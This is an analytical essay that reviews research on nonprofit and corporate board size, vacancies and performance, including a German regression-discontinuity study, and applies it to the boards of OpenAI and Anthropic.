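Olson (2000), in *Agency theory in the not-for-profit sector*, studied members of the Council of Independent Colleges, an association of private American colleges. He used panel regression to follow the same colleges over several years, and measured performance by total revenue and gift income. When a college's board grew, both measures later rose. They also rose when the board's average tenure increased or when more of its members had a background as business executives.

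The boards grew before the money arrived, so rising income is less likely to explain their larger size. But both could still have a common cause, such as a planned fundraising campaign. A college may recruit wealthy trustees before a campaign, and might have raised the money without them.

Callen, Klein and Tinkelman (2003), in *Board Composition, Committees, and Organizational Efficiency*, focused more on who sits on a board than on its size. They found that nonprofits with major donors on the board tended to be more efficient on measures such as the share of spending that went to administration. They did not treat this as proof that donors make nonprofits more efficient. Donors might watch costs closely, but they might also prefer to join charities that are already well run.

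O'Regan and Oster (2005), in *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?*, studied individual board members of nonprofits in New York City. They found some evidence that executive directors use their power to steer boards toward fundraising and away from monitoring. They described their results on how board structure relates to members' performance as suggestive, so the study offers little help in choosing a board's size.

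Two studies examine what determines board size, which complicates treating it as a cause. In *Determinants of Nonprofit Board Size and Composition*, de Andrés-Alonso and colleagues (2009) asked why some Spanish foundations have larger boards than others. In *Nonprofit boards*, Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012) proposed that a nonprofit needs more directors as it runs more programs, and their data supported this. They also found that nonprofits with larger boards performed better overall but tied their managers' pay less closely to performance.

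If Aggarwal and his coauthors are right, a nonprofit with one program would not improve by adopting the board size of a nonprofit with ten programs. In 2023, the main task of OpenAI's nonprofit was to govern one business. It has since become a foundation that also has grants to make, so by this reasoning it has more use for eleven directors than it did then.

A broader survey found no link between a board's size and how well the board performed, as Renz (2011) reports in *Adding a Few More Pieces to the Puzzle*. Francie Ostrower led the survey, which the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, conducted among over 5,100 nonprofits in 2005. The Urban Institute's *Nonprofit Governance* describes it as the first nationally representative study of nonprofit governance. A board's performance bears more directly on oversight than a college's gift income does.

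Hartarska and Nadolnyak (2012) studied American community development loan funds, which lend in places that banks neglect. According to the College of Nurses of Ontario's *Governance Literature Review* (2016), they found that efficiency improved as boards grew, up to 13 members. Like public benefit corporations, these funds are businesses with a social purpose. But researchers can measure the results of lending within a few years, which they can't do for efforts to protect humanity from a dangerous technology.

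### Why fundraising is a poor measure of a board's work

Several of these studies measure a board's performance by how much money the organization takes in, partly because that figure is easy to find in financial reports. This measure is reasonable for a college that depends on gifts, but it can be misleading for a board whose main job is to restrain a business.

Aggarwal and his colleagues explained the problem in an earlier paper, *Access, Board Size and Incentives in Nonprofit Firms*. In their model, people who bring assets to a nonprofit receive board seats in return, because they want a say in what its manager does. These directors value the nonprofit's activities differently. As more of them join, the nonprofit can raise more money, but the manager's incentives, which are one form of control over the manager, become weaker.

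The findings from New York City support the same conclusion. If an executive director persuades the board to spend its time on donors, income may rise because the board has stopped asking difficult questions, and a researcher who measured only income would count this as a success.

Anthropic's public offering shows that investment is weak evidence about a mission safeguard. Investors were buying a share of future profits, and the lack of any announced successor to Jay Kreps did not deter them.

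A better measure would record whether the board learned of serious problems, whether it acted on them and whether its decision held. OpenAI's board in 2023 did badly on the first and third of these. It had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and it reversed its dismissal of Altman within days. But such events are rare, often secret and hard to score, which is probably why researchers use revenue instead.

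### What studies of companies have found

Research on companies has better data, because companies report profits and listed companies have a share price. An early study of large American firms, *Higher Market Valuation of Companies with a Small Board of Directors* (Yermack, 1996), examined 452 companies between 1984 and 1991. It found that companies with larger boards had a lower Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by roughly what its assets would cost to replace. It also found that chief executives of companies with small boards had more reason to fear dismissal after poor results.

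Large companies have large boards, so the pattern might not have held at smaller companies. Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998) tested it on small and midsize Finnish companies in *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* and again found that companies with larger boards were less profitable.

Most later studies also found a negative correlation. Jenter and his coauthors cite eight, covering countries from Switzerland to Malaysia. Two others, on the Netherlands and South Korea, found no significant correlation, and two, on Australia and on American banks, found a positive one.

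#### What else could explain the pattern

A correlation between large boards and poor results has at least three possible explanations. Large boards may harm companies. Poor results may lead companies to add directors (reverse causation), as when a firm in distress brings in people to rescue it. Or something else may affect both, and Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) give the chief executive's past performance as an example in *Boards of Directors*. A successful chief executive might gain enough influence to shape the board and might also go on producing good results, even if the board's size had no effect on those results.

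Owners and managers choose a board's size for reasons, many of which researchers cannot observe. If every company had already chosen the size that suited it best, companies with small boards could still perform differently from companies with large ones, and forcing a company to change its board's size could make it worse off.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) found evidence for this in *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?* They separated complex American companies, which need more advice, from simple ones. Tobin's Q rose with board size among the complex companies and fell among the simple ones. This difference explains the U-shaped curve that appeared when the two groups were combined, which seemed to show that a board should be either very small or very large.

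They also found some evidence that companies that spend heavily on research, as AI developers do, benefit from having more insiders on the board, since outsiders may not understand the work. But they measured the benefit to the company's market value, and an insider who understands a model well may also have the most to gain from releasing it.

### A German law that forces some boards to grow

To test whether size itself does harm, researchers need companies whose boards are larger for reasons unrelated to performance. Jenter and his coauthors found them in Germany, where companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, oversees and advises the managers. The supervisory board's work resembles that of a nonprofit's outside directors.

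Since 1976, German law has set a minimum size for the supervisory board according to the number of employees in Germany:

| Employees in Germany | Minimum number of supervisory directors |
|---|---|
| More than 2,000, up to 10,000 | 12 |
| More than 10,000, up to 20,000 | 16 |
| More than 20,000 | 20 |

A company with 10,100 employees is very similar to one with 9,900, but it must have four more directors. If profits drop abruptly just above 10,000 employees, the larger board is a likely cause. This threshold suits the comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, because nothing else in the regulations changes there. At 2,000 employees, the share of seats that workers elect also rises, so researchers couldn't tell which change had affected profits.

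The researchers used data from 1987 to 2016. Their main sample had 67 companies with 7,500 to 12,500 employees, which gave 454 yearly observations. They measured performance two years after counting the employees, to leave time for the board to change and for the change to have an effect.

Return on assets (here, profit before interest and taxes divided by total assets) was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points lower for companies just above the threshold. Their Tobin's Q was 0.17 to 0.23 lower, compared with an average of 1.35.

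These figures understate the effect of a large board, because crossing the line did not always change the board's size. About 40% of the companies below it already had at least sixteen directors, often by choice, and 11% of those above it had fewer. To correct for this, the researchers divided the drop in performance by the increase in the chance of having a large board. For example, if crossing the line lowers returns by 2.4 points and makes a large board 40 percentage points more likely, a large board would lower returns by 2.4 ÷ 0.4, or 6 points. In a wider sample of companies with 5,000 to 15,000 employees, they estimated a drop of between 4.9 and 6.2 points.

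The corrected figures are less reliable than the simple drop at the legal threshold. When the link between the threshold and actual board size is weak, chance differences can distort the division, a problem known as weak-instrument bias. The researchers advise caution about the exact size of these estimates and call the corresponding estimates for Tobin's Q unreliable.

#### A second test, from the 1970s

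Managers can control how many people they employ, so some might have stayed below 10,000 to avoid a larger board. The researchers found no sign of this. Companies did not cluster just below 10,000 employees, and those near the threshold did not shift jobs abroad. But the researchers could not rule out such avoidance, so they also studied the introduction of the law.

They compared 38 companies that had more than 10,000 employees in 1975 with 38 smaller ones, before and after the law took effect. Both groups had to enlarge their boards and give half the seats to employee representatives, but the larger companies had to add more seats. Their return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points relative to the smaller companies, and their Tobin's Q fell by 0.04 to 0.10. This sample is also small, so the differences could be due to chance, and the larger companies may have done worse in those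 years for other reasons. But two methods and two periods gave similar results for profits, which makes it less likely that either chance or those other reasons explain the whole decline.

#### How a larger board might do harm

The underperformance lasted, so new directors learning the job does not fully explain it. Companies with large boards had lower profit margins, which suggests weaker cost control, and investors reacted less favorably to their acquisition announcements. The extra directors also appeared busier and less experienced, but these differences could have been due to chance.

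Contrary to expectations, large boards did not pay executives more or replace chief executives less often. The finding on replacement is relevant to OpenAI because one argument against a large board is that it would be too slow or divided to dismiss anyone. The German data do not support that argument, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

This is better evidence of cause than the correlations in other countries, but it concerns an increase from about twelve directors to sixteen. Half of the directors represented employees, so employees and shareholders each gained two seats. The researchers left out companies whose purpose is mainly charitable, scientific or educational, which the law exempts. They also measured the effect on profit, which a mission board may have good reason to sacrifice.

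### Boards of three to nine

Boards described as small in this research are often large by the standards of an AI developer. The Ontario review describes "small" boards in the literature as having six to nine members, a range that includes the OpenAI board that critics called unusually small.

| Boards | Usual number of directors |
|---|---|
| US nonprofits in the survey that BoardSource cited | Median of 15 |
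| German companies just below the 10,000 line | Median of 12, average of 13.8 |
| German companies just above it | Median of 16, average of 16.0 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit in November 2023 | 6, then 4, then 3 |
| Anthropic after Jay Kreps left | 6 |

The German study provides essentially no evidence about boards of nine or fewer, because the law required at least twelve directors. At least half of the nonprofits in the older American survey also had more than nine directors, since the median was 15.

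Listed American companies come closer. The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025) reports that more than half of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the US stock market, have eight to ten directors. Boards in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, typically have ten to twelve. Few companies in either index have fewer than six. Research on these companies could therefore help a board choose between eight seats and ten, but it includes few boards of five and hardly any of three.

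American boards have also moved toward the upper end of this range. According to research that Jenter and his coauthors cite, the average board of a US public company shrank from 11 members to 9 after the 1950s, even as companies became much larger. Similarly, when countries introduced quotas for women on boards, most companies replaced men instead of adding seats. Companies evidently see a drawback to larger boards, though a chief executive might also prefer a small board for personal convenience.

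The most useful evidence on very small boards comes from a study of almost 7,000 private companies in Denmark, *The Causal Effect of Board Size in the Performance of Small and Medium-Sized Firms* (Bennedsen, Kongsted and Nielsen, 2008). It used the number of children the chief executive had as a source of variation in board size unrelated to profits. Family firms often put relatives on the board, so firms whose chief executive had more children tended to have more directors.

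The study found a small negative effect, driven by the minority of companies with six or more directors. On smaller boards, an extra director did no measurable harm. This fits the idea that coordination becomes a problem only after the first few members, and it suggests that a board of three has little reason to avoid adding a fourth or fifth.

The method has an obvious weakness, since the number of children might affect a family business in other ways, such as who inherits or how much cash the owners withdraw. The additional directors were also often relatives. A son or daughter probably adds less independent judgment than an outside expert would, so the study may understate how useful extra directors are.

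None of this research identifies an ideal board size for OpenAI or Anthropic. The theory favors an odd number of directors who do not all depend on the same source of information. The company studies suggest that the drawbacks of adding directors increase at some point, perhaps as early as six directors in a small family firm and perhaps beyond twelve in a large one. The charity studies suggest that more directors help when an organization has many activities or needs donors. On a board of five, replacing a director who always agrees with the chief executive may well improve decisions more than adding a sixth director would.

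### Whether anyone has measured vacancies

Researchers usually count directors in office, so they treat a five-seat board with no vacancies and a seven-seat board with two vacancies as the same. But under Delaware's default rules, the seven-seat board has a higher quorum.

American tax filings make it hard to tell whether a nonprofit's board has vacancies or was formally made smaller. Nonprofits report how many voting members their board had at the end of the year, but not how many seats the bylaws authorize, so a drop from nine to seven could mean either.

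CICP's *Board Recruitment, Renewal, and Resilience* found that 58% of participating charities had an open board position in May 2026. CICP is a Carleton University project that regularly polls Canadian charities. A single empty seat at Anthropic is ordinary by that standard. The share was 76% among arts organizations and about half among charities that relieve poverty.

In the same survey, 43% of the charities found it difficult or very difficult to recruit directors. The figure was 63% among small charities and 40% among large ones, but only 48 small charities answered, so their figure is much less certain. Some respondents blamed a shrinking pool of volunteers, and one described a community of 16,000 people with more than 100 nonprofits competing for directors.

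American charities reported similar trouble in BoardSource's previous survey. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* lists the reasons they gave: too few interested people, too few with the right skills, and the time the job takes. A famous AI developer should find volunteers more easily, though conflicts of interest rule many out.

These surveys show how common vacancies are but not their effects. CICP did not compare the performance of charities with and without open seats. An "open position" may also differ from a legal vacancy. A charity whose bylaws allow five to fifteen directors might report an opening because it would like a tenth director, even if it has set its authorized number at nine.

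The German study did not measure the effect of vacancies, which appear in the data as brief dips in board size. When a board of sixteen fell to fifteen for a single year and then recovered, the researchers still counted it as a large board. They had good reason to treat such dips as noise, because they wanted to measure the lasting effect of size.

Researchers can also study directors' sudden deaths, which are unplanned and seldom caused by poor performance. *The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) found that a company's share price fell by 0.85% on average when an independent director died unexpectedly. That fall reflects both the loss of the person's abilities and the temporary vacancy. It also reflects investors' expectations about profits, which would be of little help in judging a mission trust.

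To separate the two effects, a researcher would need records of how long each seat stayed empty. The researcher could then compare boards that lost similar directors but replaced them after one month or after twelve. Even this comparison could mislead, because a well-run organization probably finds successors faster and would look better afterward whether or not the empty seat did any harm.
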